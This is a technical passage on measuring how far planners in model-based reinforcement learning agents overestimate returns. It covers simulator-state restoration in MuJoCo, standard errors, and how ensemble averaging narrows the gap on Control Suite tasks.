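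The total gap can be smaller than the measured gap. If the true value of the end state were 58 instead of 45, the value head would be underestimating it, and the total gap would be 2.9, a third of the measured gap.

If the dynamics and reward models were perfect, the measured gap would be zero however wrong the value head was. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) reports a related failure. Its planner moves a simulated robot arm and scores a plan by how close the arm comes to a target within five steps. The planner has no value head, but its score is likewise used to judge where a short rollout ends. Even with the real simulator in place of the learned model, and so no prediction error, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps away instead of five. Useful plans may first have to move away from a distant target, for instance to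 position the gripper, and a score based on closeness does not reward that movement.

### The procedure

Measuring the gap requires a trained agent and a simulator but no further training. The steps are as follows.

1. Load a checkpoint, which is a copy of the agent's networks and replay buffer saved at one moment in training.
2. Draw a few hundred replay states for which the full simulator state is available.
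3. Encode each state, run the planner and compute the planned return of the plan it returns.
4. Restore the simulator to the starting state.
5. Run the plan's H actions without replanning, and record the rewards and the final observation.
6. Encode the final observation, apply the value head and compute the simulator reference. Subtract it from the planned return to get the measured gap.
7. Score the policy network's own actions from the same starting state with the learned models, then repeat steps 4 to 6 for them.
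8. Average over the starting states and compute standard errors.

The plan needs to be scored separately in step 3, because MPPI draws it after the last round of scoring. It may differ from the plan the agent would have chosen while acting, because a planner that starts from a replay state has no previous plan to build on unless the experimenter saved one.

Some agents also carry a memory from step to step, and the experimenter has to restore that too. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can matter by comparing planners that keep the world model's recurrent state, its running memory, with planners that reset it at every planning step. Keeping the memory raised returns in all four comparisons, by 9 to 18 points for models with the usual training and by 2 to 13 points for models trained with the paper's own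 method. The TD-MPC agents encode each observation by itself, so they don't have this problem.

Step 7 provides a baseline. Errors shared by all action sequences from a state inflate the scores of both the plan and the policy network's actions. Suppose that in the worked example the learned models give the policy network's actions a score of 55 and the simulator reference for them is 53. The learned models then score the plan 6.2 points higher than the policy network's actions, but by the simulator reference the plan is 0.6 points worse. The policy network's actions have a gap of 2 points, so 2 points of the plan's measured gap of 8.7 are shared and the other 6.7 are specific to the plan.

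The comparison works only if both scores are for the same actions. One way to ensure this is to let the policy network act inside the dynamics model for H steps, record its actions and run that fixed sequence in the simulator. If the policy network instead reacted to the simulator's states, it would choose different actions from the second step on, and the difference between the scores would include the benefit of reacting.

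The same design works for planners without a value head. *CriticJEPA* (2026) applies it to a simulated four-legged robot navigating a maze from camera images. The planner uses up to 90 gradient steps through the model to adjust its actions so that the predicted latent moves closer to a subgoal's latent. From each saved state, *CriticJEPA* ran the resulting actions in the simulator for a fixed number of steps, encoded the final image and measured its distance to the same subgoal as the true cost. As the search went on, the predicted cost kept falling, but the amount by which the true cost exceeded it rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Because the planner's score covers only what happens within the rollout, executing the actions checks all of it except the encoder.

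### Scoring each plan with every estimate

An agent with an ensemble can compute a planned return from a single dynamics model and a single value head, or by averaging over all of them. Evers and colleagues compare the two estimates by cross-scoring. They run the planner twice from each state, once with each estimate, and then score both plans with both estimates and in the simulator.

| | Score from single networks | Score from the ensemble | Simulator reference |
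|---|---|---|---|
| Plan found with single networks | Inflated by the search | Partly independent check | Outcome of the H steps |
| Plan found with the ensemble | Partly independent check | Inflated by the search | Outcome of the H steps |

Each row shows how much of a plan's score remains under a different estimate, and the last column shows which plan does better by the simulator reference. Without cross-scoring, the comparison would rely on each planner's score for its own plan, and the planner with the larger errors could easily look better.

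Whether a second score removes the optimizer's curse depends on its errors. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be two scores for plan i, let $v_i$ be its true return, and let w be the plan with the highest A. If the errors in B average zero and are independent of those in A, then

$$\mathbb{E}[B_w]=\sum_i \Pr(w=i)\,\mathbb{E}[B_i]=\sum_i \Pr(w=i)\,v_i=\mathbb{E}[v_w]\;\le\;\max_i v_i.$$

*Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) uses this weighted average to show that the second score is too low as an estimate of the best available return, because A sometimes picks an inferior plan. The second score is still right on average for the chosen plan, so it can be used to measure how far that plan's predicted return exceeds its true return.

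The argument comes from work on Q-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates a value for each action. It updates each estimate towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state, so every update is subject to the optimizer's curse. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in 2010, learns two sets of estimates and uses one to pick the next action and the other to value it. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) traces the underlying estimator to Stone (1974) and compares the second set of estimates to cross-validation, which tests a model on data it was not fitted to. According to *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021), picking and valuing actions with the same estimates gives a result that is too high on average, while using two independent sets gives one that is too low.

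If the errors in A and B are positively correlated, the second score still contains part of the overestimate. When the errors are normally distributed with the same spread and have correlation ρ, the second score retains a fraction ρ of the excess from selection. In the example of 512 plans that are all worth 60, the best first score averages about 90. An independent second score of the winning plan would average 60, but it would average 75 with a correlation of 0.5 and 87 with a correlation of 0.9. *Self-correcting Q-Learning* (2020) deliberately builds a partly correlated estimator, whose result lies between the overestimate from one set and the underestimate from two.

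*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) describes the same problem in neural networks. Double DQN, a widely used algorithm, picks actions with the current network and values them with an older copy of it. The two networks remain correlated, and some overestimation persists. Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained two sets of estimates on different batches of data, with each set learning from the other's values. Across 57 Atari games, this method reduced overestimation further and outperformed Double DQN in 47 of them, even though the two sets shared most of their network's layers.

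The simulator reference is only partly independent of the planned return. In the decomposition, the planned return's error consists of the reward error, the change in predicted value, and the value head's error at the real end state. The simulator reference contains only the last of these. Rescoring a plan in the simulator therefore removes whatever the search gained by exploiting the dynamics and reward models, but not what it gained by steering the robot into states that the value head overrates, because the same value head scores those states again.

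Using a different value head for the second score would only partly help. Evers and colleagues train their two heads on the same batches and towards the same target, so both learn any error in that target. Scoring with the ensemble is not independent either when single networks found the plan, because the ensemble includes those networks. If each network added its own error to the score, averaging over four dynamics models and two value heads would keep a quarter of the error from the dynamics model used in the search and half of the error from the value head. Averaging would not reduce errors that all members share.

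The split of the measured gap assumes that the planned return and the simulator reference use the same value head. If the planner uses one head and the reference averages two, the gap also includes the difference between that head and the average at the real end state. An experimenter can report this difference as a separate term or compute the reference with the planner's head.

### Restoring the simulator

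Mistakes in step 4 are easy to miss because a slightly wrong starting state still produces a plausible rollout. MuJoCo's documentation lists the components of the integration state, which is everything that determines the next simulation step.

| Component | Contents | When leaving it out matters |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Positions, velocities, actuator activations, past control and sensor values | Always, though past values matter only if the model contains delays |
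| Time | The simulation clock | If a controller or reward depends on it |
| Plugin state | Variables belonging to extensions of the engine | If the model uses such extensions |
| User inputs | Control signals, extra forces, poses of externally moved bodies, switches for constraints, free user data | If the environment sets them and does not overwrite them |
| Warm start | Accelerations from the previous step | If the rollout must repeat exactly |

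Restoring the integration state is not always enough. It doesn't include the simulator's physical model, such as masses and body sizes, so if a training set-up varies the robot's mass from episode to episode, the experimenter has to save the mass as well. MuJoCo can also put resting objects to sleep, which means it stops computing their motion until something disturbs them. Restoring an integration state wakes them up, and only copying the engine's entire data structure keeps them asleep.

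The task may also have variables that the physics engine does not store. For example, dm_control, the software package that includes the Control Suite, has a task called *go to target*. At the start of each episode, the task's code places the target at a random position and clears a flag that records failure. If an experimenter restores only the robot's positions and velocities, the robot will be in the right place but may be rewarded for reaching the wrong target.

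Episode timers cause a similar problem. In the Reacher task of Gymnasium, a standard library of environments, no state ends the episode, but the episode stops after 50 steps by default. A three-step rollout from step 49 would run into this limit unless the experimenter resets the timer. In tasks that end when the robot falls, however, the ending is part of the task, so the simulator reference should count no rewards or end value after the fall, even if the planner added the value of a robot still standing.

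A replay buffer of observations lacks all this, so the simplest solution is to save the integration state and task variables with every entry during training. If the simulator is deterministic, one can instead restart the episode from its original random seed and repeat the recorded actions up to the desired state.

The experimenter should test that states restore correctly before measuring the shortfall. ubi-coro's tutorial *Restoring the MuJoCo State* saves a state, takes five random steps, restores the state, recomputes the quantities that depend on it and checks that the saved and restored numbers agree. This confirms that the saved numbers were restored, but it can't reveal a variable that nobody saved. A replay test is stricter. The experimenter restores a state from the buffer, applies the action the agent took there during training, and compares the resulting observation and reward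 with the recorded ones. If the observations agree but the rewards don't, a task variable is probably missing. A tiny difference that grows over several steps points to the warm start or to different hardware. The replay must also hold each action for the same number of simulator steps as in training.

The simulator determines how close the agreement should be. Isaac Lab is a robot-learning framework that uses the PhysX engine. According to its documentation, *Reproducibility and Determinism*, rigid bodies and jointed robots move identically in repeated runs on the same hardware and software version. Rounding can make results differ between machines, and PhysX does not guarantee identical results for cloth or soft bodies.

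### Randomness and hidden variables

In a simulator with random disturbances, the true return is an average over many possible outcomes, and a single rollout samples only one. If the simulator reference for one plan has a standard deviation of 4 across runs, averaging 16 runs reduces the standard error to 1. Statements about individual states, such as how often the plan does worse than the policy network's actions, require repeated runs. Repeated runs matter less for the average gap. With one run from each of 512 states, this randomness contributes only 0.18 to the standard error of the average, so extra simulator time is better used on more starting states.

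Loading a saved simulator state also restores variables that the agent cannot observe, as Jiang (2025) points out in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*. In an environment where the floor's friction varies, for example, the rollout uses the saved friction, but the planner doesn't know it and can at best predict the average return over the friction values that fit what it has observed. Running a plan under the same uncertainty would require drawing the hidden variables from their probability distribution given the history of observations and actions, which is often infeasible in a complex simulator.

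Averaging over many saved states largely avoids this difficulty. Jiang notes that a hidden state that arises naturally in a simulated episode is a correct draw from that distribution. One rollout from each of many saved states therefore gives the right average. But a hundred rollouts from the same saved state all have the same friction, so their average can differ from what a well-informed planner should predict.

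### Which states, and how many runs

The measured gap depends on the states, actions and horizon that the experimenter chose. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) uses a similar test, which compares predicted and real outcomes under the same actions, and defines every result relative to a set of measured quantities, a horizon and a distribution of starting states and action sequences. A replay buffer contains states from early training, when the walker mostly lay on the floor, as well as recent ones. States from new episodes are therefore better for measuring how much the current planner overestimates returns while acting.

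That paper also identifies prediction errors in physical terms. It fits linear probes that recover task quantities from the latent, then applies them after the world model has rolled the latent forward. For the walker, such a probe could show whether the world model mispredicted torso height or speed, which can't be determined from the gap in return alone.

Comparisons between two planners should start both from the same states and average the differences in their scores. Returns vary greatly between a walker in mid-stride and one on the floor, and this variation cancels out when both planners start from the same state. Suppose each planner's scores have a standard deviation of 30 across states, and the two scores from a given state have a correlation of 0.95. The difference between the planners' average scores then has a standard error of 1.9 with 512 separate states for each planner, but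 only 0.4 with 512 shared states.

The usual standard error, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by the square root of the number of states, treats the states as independent. It can be too small because states from the same episode resemble one another. After 50,000 simulator steps, a buffer contains only 50 Control Suite episodes, so 512 draws include about ten from each. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.2 within an episode, the standard error is about 1.5, but the usual formula gives 0.9. Averaging the gaps within each episode and then computing the standard error over those averages accounts for this correlation.

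Even a correct standard error over states applies only to the trained checkpoint being tested. Another training run, with different random weights and experience, may produce networks with quite different errors. Suppose three runs have average gaps of 4, 9 and 14. The overall average is 9, with a standard error over runs of 2.9. Pooling 512 states from each run and ignoring which run they came from would give a standard error of about 0.5, which would make the result look far more certain than it is. Claims about a training method therefore need standard errors over runs.

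The published measurements use both kinds. Evers and colleagues give standard errors over states for their cross-scoring. For learning curves, *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, 2026), a master's thesis on the same agent, multiplies the standard error over training runs by 1.96 to get a 95% confidence interval. That multiplier suits large samples. For a single task with three runs, the multiplier from Student's t-distribution is 4.30, which would widen the interval in the example above from 9 ± 6 to 9 ± 12. Evers also reports that the intervals in an earlier set of tests of the agent's components were too narrow, and replaces them with intervals based on a summary score for each run.

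These measurements need no new training, so they are easy to repeat. The thesis describes a tool that loads saved networks and replay buffers, runs the planner on demand, and lets the user change its settings and inspect each stage of the search. Checkpoints from several training runs would therefore be enough to compute standard errors across runs.

### Physical robots

None of this works directly on a physical robot, which can't return to the same instant of a stride. Jiang observes that a real system's hidden variables aren't recorded, so nobody can restore them. Even a robot arm can return only to roughly the same pose, so repeated trials would differ in their starting states as well as their outcomes.

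One can measure the gap in a simulation of the robot, but the simulator is also a model. The difference between the planned return and the return the physical robot would get is the total gap measured in the simulator plus the simulator's own error. If the simulator's floor has more grip than the real one, a plan can achieve its predicted return in simulation and still make the real robot slip. To check the simulator, one can set it to states recorded from the real robot and compare its next state with what the real robot did next. Hidden variables are a problem here again, because the recordings contain only what the sensors measured.

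## What did the comparison show on four control tasks?

Evers and colleagues cross-scored plans from their agent on four Control Suite tasks. Plans found with one dynamics model and one value head had very high predicted returns but did much worse in the simulator, often worse than the policy network's actions. When the planner averaged over the ensemble, it predicted a smaller advantage over the policy network, which was closer to the simulator reference.

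### The set-up

The tasks range from a simple arm to a dog with dozens of joints. For each task, Evers and colleagues loaded a checkpoint from training and ran the planner from 512 replay states.

| Task | Goal | Action dimensions | Training steps at checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-hard | Bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a small target | 2 | 50,000 |
| Quadruped-walk | Walk on four legs | 12 | 50,000 |
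| Dog-stand | Stand upright | 38 | 50,000 |
| Humanoid-walk | Walk on two legs | 21 | 300,000 |

The planner searched twice from each state, looking three steps ahead both times. The first search scored candidates with one of the four dynamics models and one of the two value heads. The second used the average over all eight combinations,

$$\hat Q_{\text{ens}}(a)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\hat Q_{ij}(a),$$

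where $\hat Q_{ij}$ is the planned return from dynamics model i and value head j. Evers and colleagues then cross-scored both plans, with three real steps in the simulator reference.

Each search ran for six rounds with 64 candidate plans per round, three of them from the policy network, and kept the best eight. The agent uses these reduced settings when it refreshes the stored examples that its policy network imitates. Evers and colleagues point out that the robot never carries out these refreshed plans, so no new experience corrects the errors behind them. The policy network can therefore learn to imitate an overrated plan that was never tested in the simulator.

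### From three steps to an episode

The results are not raw returns. Evers and colleagues subtract the score of the policy network's mean action, meaning its proposal without random noise, and scale the difference from three steps to an episode of 500 decisions. If G is any of the three scores, the scaled advantage is

$$\Delta R=\frac{500}{3}\big[G(\text{plan})-G(\text{policy network})\big]\approx 167\,\big[G(\text{plan})-G(\text{policy network})\big].$$

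In the walker example, the learned models scored the plan 6.19 points above the policy network's actions, while the simulator reference scored it 0.56 points below them. Multiplied by the scaling factor of 167, these advantages are about 1,030 and −93. Errors shared by the plan and the policy network's actions cancel, so the difference between the unscaled advantages is the part of the measured gap that is specific to the plan.

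Evers and colleagues don't say whether the policy network's actions in the simulator are fixed in advance or chosen in response to the states it reaches. Choosing them in response would probably raise the policy network's score and make both kinds of plan look worse by the same amount. That could help explain why some plans score below the policy network, but not why one kind of plan does better than the other.

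The performance-difference lemma shows when it is fair to multiply by 167. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits the lemma to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). For an episode of N decisions, it expresses the difference in expected score between a policy μ and a policy π as

$$J(\mu)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\mu}\big[Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)-V^\pi(s_t)\big].$$

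Here $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return from taking μ's action once and then following π. The bracketed term is the advantage of that action, and the average is over the states μ visits.

A similar sum works for three-action plans. Suppose the robot carries out each plan in full before making another, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the undiscounted reward that the policy network would earn from s in the rest of the episode. For a number of decisions N that is divisible by three, the advantages of successive plans add up to

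$$\sum_{k=0}^{N/3-1}\big[r_{3k}+r_{3k+1}+r_{3k+2}+V^\pi(s_{3k+3})-V^\pi(s_{3k})\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}r_t-V^\pi(s_0).$$

Every value except the first is added once and subtracted once, and no reward remains after the last decision, so on average the right-hand side equals the planner's episode score minus the policy network's. An episode of 500 decisions contains about 167 plans, so an average advantage of D per plan adds about 167D to the score.

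This requires averaging over the states that the robot would visit while following the plans, but the replay states come from the agent's past behaviour, including its clumsy early attempts. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on a reinforcement learning algorithm, describes a related danger, in which a policy that looks better than its predecessor can do worse if it more often reaches states where it has had no training.

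One-off gains cause the largest distortion because the scaling counts them many times. Suppose a quadruped is lying on its back in 10% of the replay states, and a plan that turns it over gains 50 points. In all other states, planning gains 0.2 points. The average advantage is 5.18 points, which scales to about 860. But in an episode that starts with the robot on its back, it has to turn over only once, so the real gain is about 50 + 166 × 0.2, or 83 points.

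Discounting is another mismatch. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves a discounted version of the lemma, in which later advantages count for less. With γ = 0.99, a constant advantage of 1 point per three-step plan over an endless run adds up to 1/(1 − γ³), or about 34 points of discounted return. The scaled advantage multiplies discounted three-step scores by the undiscounted factor of 167, so it does not strictly predict either the episode score or the discounted return. The real agent also replans after every action rather than every third one.

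Bars for the same task can still be compared, because they are all scaled by the same factor, which changes neither their order nor their size relative to their error bars. But a scaled advantage of 200 does not mean the agent would score 200 points more by planning.

### What the scores showed

Evers and colleagues plot the scaled advantages in a bar chart without printing the values, but the axis labels show their rough size. The labels go up to 400 for reacher-hard and dog-stand, 2,000 for quadruped-walk and 200 for humanoid-walk. Dividing these by 167 gives three-step differences of 2.4, 12 and 1.2 points. No axis has a label below zero, so the single-network plans probably fell short of the policy network by much less than they were predicted to beat it.

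These points are on a different scale from those in the walker example, which assumed a maximum reward of 1 per decision. Here the agent adds the rewards from the two simulator steps in each decision, so a decision can earn up to 2 points, a perfect episode scores 1,000, and the highest possible discounted return is 200.

Quadruped-walk stands out on this scale. If its tallest bar comes close to the top label, its scaled advantage is nearly twice the score of a perfect episode, which is more than any planner could achieve. Three decisions can earn at most 5.94 points after discounting, so at least half of a 12-point difference would have to come from the value heads. Some of the difference could still be real, because recoveries from awkward positions would inflate the scaled advantage even if the predictions were perfect.

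On reacher-hard, the advantage of 2.4 points is small compared with the return. Evers and colleagues plot four example states for this task, with predicted returns of roughly 140 to 200, so the advantage is between 1% and 2% of the total. A value head that is accurate to within a few per cent can still wrongly rank a plan above the policy network's actions.

The smaller predicted advantage of the ensemble plans is not itself evidence that they are better. For any set of candidate plans,

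$$\max_a\frac18\sum_{i,j}\hat Q_{ij}(a)\;\le\;\frac18\sum_{i,j}\max_a\hat Q_{ij}(a).$$

The left side is the best score under the ensemble, and the right side is the average of the best scores under each of the eight single-network combinations. The policy network's average score is the same in both cases. So with a perfect search, averaging must lower the predicted advantage or leave it unchanged, whether or not the plans improve. The important evidence is that, in the simulator, the ensemble plans outperformed the policy network's actions and the single-network plans often did not.

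Evers and colleagues conclude that averaging prevents the planner from exploiting errors in a single dynamics model and value head. It would be safer to say that averaging reduces this exploitation, since the ensemble's predictions agreed with the simulator more closely but not exactly.

### Predicted paths through latent space

Evers and colleagues also plot individual plans from reacher-hard, quadruped-walk and dog-stand, using four starting states per task. They reduce the latents to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Each plot shows the path predicted by every dynamics model, the average path, and the path the robot took in the simulator. A second plot shows how the estimated return changes as the rollout grows from zero to three steps.

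This gallery compares two planners that use the ensemble. One maximizes the average planned return, and the other maximizes that average minus a penalty for disagreement among the networks. Evers and colleagues report that the penalty tends to keep the four predicted paths closer together, even when the predicted return remains competitive.

The return axis runs only from about 48 to 49 in two of the quadruped states, but from 50 to 125 in the other two. Large changes in estimated return therefore seem to be concentrated in some states. This would happen if the robot had to recover from a bad position in those states, but the changes could also be errors. Determining which explanation is right requires the simulator.

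The gallery shows what disagreement looks like, but it does not test whether ensemble plans are better than single-network plans. Four dynamics models can all predict the same wrong path, and errors in the other 510 dimensions may not be visible in the two shown. Twelve states are also too few to establish how often anything happens.

### Other explanations for the ensemble's lead

Evers and colleagues built the single-network planner from one dynamics model and one value head, both taken from an agent trained with the whole ensemble. During training, this agent also chose its actions with an ensemble planner. When one of its plans exploited an error, the robot carried out the first action, and the result went into the replay buffer, where it could help correct the error. Plans that exploited one particular combination of networks were not tested this way. BMPC does get this kind of correction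 because it acts with a single dynamics model, so its gap could be smaller than that of the single-network planner here.

BMPC's gap could also be larger. The ensemble agent's reward model and value heads learn from latents predicted by all four dynamics models, which Evers suggests may make them less sensitive to any one model's mistakes. If so, a single combination from this agent would be more reliable than BMPC's networks. Repeating the measurement on BMPC checkpoints would show which effect is stronger. This experiment only shows what happens when an ensemble agent plans with part of its ensemble, so it doesn't establish the size of BMPC's gap.

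The comparison also doesn't show which part of the ensemble accounts for the improvement, because the ensemble has four dynamics models instead of one and two value heads instead of one. Two more planners, which could run on the existing checkpoints, would separate these effects. One would use a single dynamics model with both value heads, and the other would use four dynamics models with a single value head.

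The search was also weaker than the one the agent uses to act. It scored 384 candidates, in six rounds of 64, compared with 3,072 in normal acting. The acting planner also looks six steps ahead instead of three and averages the planned returns for horizons of one to six. For the dog and the humanoid, its default settings add two more rounds. More search and longer rollouts could widen the gap, but averaging over horizons may offset some of this, so the results could understate or overstate the gap during acting. They apply most directly to the refreshed examples for the policy network, because the agent uses 64 candidates and a three-step horizon to produce those.

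The error bars are standard errors over states, so they leave out variation between training runs. They may also be too narrow for the three checkpoints at 50,000 steps, because about ten states come from each episode. The humanoid's buffer contains about 300 episodes, so on average each contributes fewer than two of its 512 states. Each task had a separately trained agent, so it is less likely that one unusual training run produced the overall pattern. The comparison used only one checkpoint per task, so it does not measure whether the gap shrinks as training continues.

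Another problem is that the simulator reference uses the agent's own value heads. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TD-M(PC)²* that value heads in this family of agents can severely overestimate returns, especially in high-dimensional tasks. The scaled advantage removes only the part of this error that the plan and the policy network's actions share.

The rest can favour the ensemble plans. Suppose all plans from a state are equally good, but each value head makes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point at the real end state. A planner that uses one head to pick the best of 64 candidates will choose a plan that this head overrates by about 2.3 points. The simulator reference averages both heads, so it overrates that plan by only 1.2 points. The ensemble planner chooses a plan that the average of the two heads overrates by 1.7 points, and the simulator reference uses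 the same average, so it keeps all of that error. The ensemble plan then appears to be 0.5 points better, a scaled advantage of about 80, although the two plans are equally good.

The real effect is probably smaller, because the two heads learn from the same batches and targets and so make similar errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the false lead in this example falls to about 0.1 points, or 19 after scaling. But the axis for humanoid-walk goes up to only 200, so even a bias of this size could matter there. To check whether the ensemble's lead is real, an experimenter could run the policy network in the simulator from the end of each plan and compare the rewards.

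## How does averaging over an ensemble change the gap?

Averaging reduces errors that differ between networks but not errors they all share. On the four Control Suite tasks, the ensemble's predictions were closer to the simulator's results than single networks' predictions were, so some of the errors must have differed between networks. How far averaging can narrow the gap depends on how strongly the networks' errors are correlated.

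### The variance of an average

Suppose that N networks predict the return of the same plan. Each prediction has an error $e_i$ with mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e_i\Big)=\frac{1}{N^2}\big[N\sigma^2+N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2\big]=\sigma^2\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\Big).$$

The square bracket contains the sum of the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances between different networks. Adding networks shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/N but leaves ρσ² unchanged.

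If each network's error has a standard deviation of σ = 10, averaging four networks reduces it to 5 when their errors are independent, but only to 7.9 when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. The optimizer's curse shrinks in proportion. A planner that picks the plan with the highest predicted return from 64 equally good plans overrates its choice by about 2.3 standard deviations if the errors are independent from plan to plan.

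| Score | Standard deviation of the error | Overrating of the best of 64 plans |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10 | about 23 |
| Average of four, ρ = 0 | 5 | about 12 |
| Average of four, ρ = 0.5 | 7.9 | about 18 |

At ρ = 0.5, averaging over even an unlimited number of networks would leave a standard deviation of 7.1 and an overrating of more than 16 points. The first four networks provide most of the possible improvement.

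Here ρ is the correlation between different networks scoring the same plan. Correlation between different plans scored by the same network has the opposite effect and reduces the overrating.

The formula covers only errors that average zero. If every network overrates every plan by 15 points, the average is also 15 points too high, and the gap grows by 15 without changing the planner's choice. A shared error that affects only some plans is worse because it can change that choice. If none of the networks has learned that the walker's foot slips when it lunges, they all score lunges too high, and their average is too high too. The planner will then choose a lunge as readily as it would with one network.

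### Whole rollouts, all pairings and several depths

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), an early planner that uses an ensemble of dynamics models. PETS trains five models, each on its own resample of the recorded data. A resample contains as many transitions as the original data, drawn with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and about 37% are missing. The resulting models should agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce.

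To score an action sequence, PETS makes many copies of the current state, called particles, and moves each one forward with one of the five models. The score is the average of the predicted rewards, without a value head. Each particle either switches to a randomly chosen model at every step or keeps the same model throughout, depending on the version. Chua and colleagues point out that the real dynamics don't change over time, so a rollout with one model represents one consistent possibility. Switching models would mix their errors, giving an individual model's errors less chance to compound.

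Evers and colleagues also roll out each dynamics model separately and average only the resulting returns. Averaging the predicted latents first would give a different answer. If one model predicts that the walker ends up standing, with a value of 60, and another predicts that it ends up on the floor, with a value of 5, the average return is 32.5. But a latent halfway between the two might represent a half-fallen posture, or no state the walker could be in, and the value head could assign it almost any value.

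Four rollouts and two value heads give eight returns for each plan, but all eight use the same reward model. For the first action, that model has the same input in every rollout, the encoding of the current state, so averaging doesn't reduce its error at that step.

When the agent acts, it also averages over rollout depths:

$$\hat Q_{\text{agg}}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat Q_h,\qquad H=6.$$

$\hat Q_h$ is the predicted return for taking only the first h actions of the plan and then following the policy network. Methods that roll out the policy network's own actions commonly average over depths. In those methods, every depth estimates the same value, and averaging reduces the noise. A planner's actions differ from the policy network's, so each depth gives the value of a different prefix of the plan, as Evers and colleagues note. The first action enters all six terms, while the sixth enters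 only one.

This changes which plan the planner picks. Suppose one plan has a predicted return of 50 at depths one to five and 80 at depth six, while another has 60 at every depth. A planner that looks only at depth six picks the first plan. The averages are 55 and 60, so the multi-horizon planner picks the second. That is the better choice if the 80 comes from the value head's error on the last latent, but not if the first plan really leads to high rewards after its sixth action.

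To measure the gap correctly, an experimenter also has to average the simulator reference over the same depths, by applying the value heads to the real state after each of the six actions. Otherwise, in this example, they would subtract a six-step reference of 80 from a planned return of 55 and find a gap of −25, even if every prediction were perfect.

### Joint training makes errors more alike

The dynamics models of Evers and colleagues have more in common with one another than those of PETS do. They train on the same batches, share an encoder, a reward model and both value heads, and differ only in their initial random weights. Evers and colleagues call this a value-equivalent ensemble and believe it is the first of its kind. In a value-equivalent world model, a latent only has to support correct predictions of reward and value, so it doesn't need to describe the whole scene.

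During training, each dynamics model rolls the same recorded actions forward and arrives at a slightly different latent. The value heads learn from all four versions, which may make them less sensitive to any one model's mistakes. But they learn a single target for all of them,

$$y(z)=R(z,a)+\gamma\,\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar V\big(f_i(z,a)\big),$$

where z is the encoding of the real state, a is an action from the policy network, and $\bar V$ averages slowly updated copies of the two value heads. Both heads learn this target on the latents of all four models. If it is 10 points too high, all eight combinations learn to be 10 points too high, and they will agree with one another.

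The dynamics models are coupled too, because the value loss also adjusts them. A wrong target therefore trains all four to produce latents with the wrong value. Joint training may both lower σ and raise ρ in the variance formula. Evers and colleagues don't report either quantity, so the net effect on the gap is unknown.

Shared targets can cause a worse problem when they are deliberately pessimistic. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied ensembles of value functions in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Their pessimistic estimate is the ensemble's mean minus its standard deviation. They compared two ways of training the networks. In one, each network learns from its own predictions, and the agent subtracts the standard deviation only at the end. In the other, which they found more common, the agent subtracts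 the standard deviation first and trains all the networks towards the resulting shared target.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the resulting estimates exactly for very wide networks. With independent targets, each network's deviations accumulate through the updates, and the penalty is the standard deviation of the result, which can't be negative. But with shared targets, the standard deviations themselves go through the updates, where some can receive negative weights. If two states have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and the weights are 1 and −0.8, the penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the estimate, so an agent meant to be pessimistic becomes optimistic. They also ran a small simulation 1,000 times with random data, and the penalty became a bonus in 221 runs.

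Evers and colleagues use a shared target that isn't pessimistic, so this reversal doesn't apply to it. TD-MPC2's target is the lower of the values from two randomly chosen heads. That is closer to the problematic case, although the proof covers the standard deviation, not the minimum.

### An uncertainty estimate that is too small

The eight returns for a plan also give a rough measure of how uncertain their average is. Evers and colleagues estimate the variance of the average as s²/8, where s² is the variance among the eight returns. This would be correct if the returns were independent, but they come from pairing four dynamics models with two value heads, so each network's error appears in more than one return. Evers and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate too small, but say it causes no trouble in practice.

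A simple model shows how far off it can be. Let each dynamics model add its own error, with variance $\sigma_f^2$, and each value head its own, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, all independent. The true variance of the average is then

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma_v^2}{2},\qquad\text{whereas } s^2/8 \text{ averages}\qquad \frac{3\sigma_f^2+2\sigma_v^2}{28},$$

using the version of the formula that Evers writes out in the thesis.

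| Source of the error | True variance of the average | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics models only ($\sigma_f^2=100$) | 25 | 10.7 |
| Value heads only ($\sigma_v^2=100$) | 50 | 7.1 |
| Half from each | 37.5 | 8.9 |

In this model, the estimate is too small by a factor that ranges from 2.3 to 7, so a planner can't correct it with a single larger coefficient. A plan whose uncertainty comes from the value heads gets a smaller estimate than one whose uncertainty comes from the dynamics models, even though the first plan's average return is less reliable. An error that all eight returns share would increase the true variance without changing the estimate.

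### Median, minimum and penalty

Averaging is one of several ways to combine an ensemble's predictions. Suppose five networks predict returns of 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 for plan A, and 55, 58, 60, 62 and 95 for plan B.

| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 62 | 66 | B |
| Median | 62 | 60 | A |
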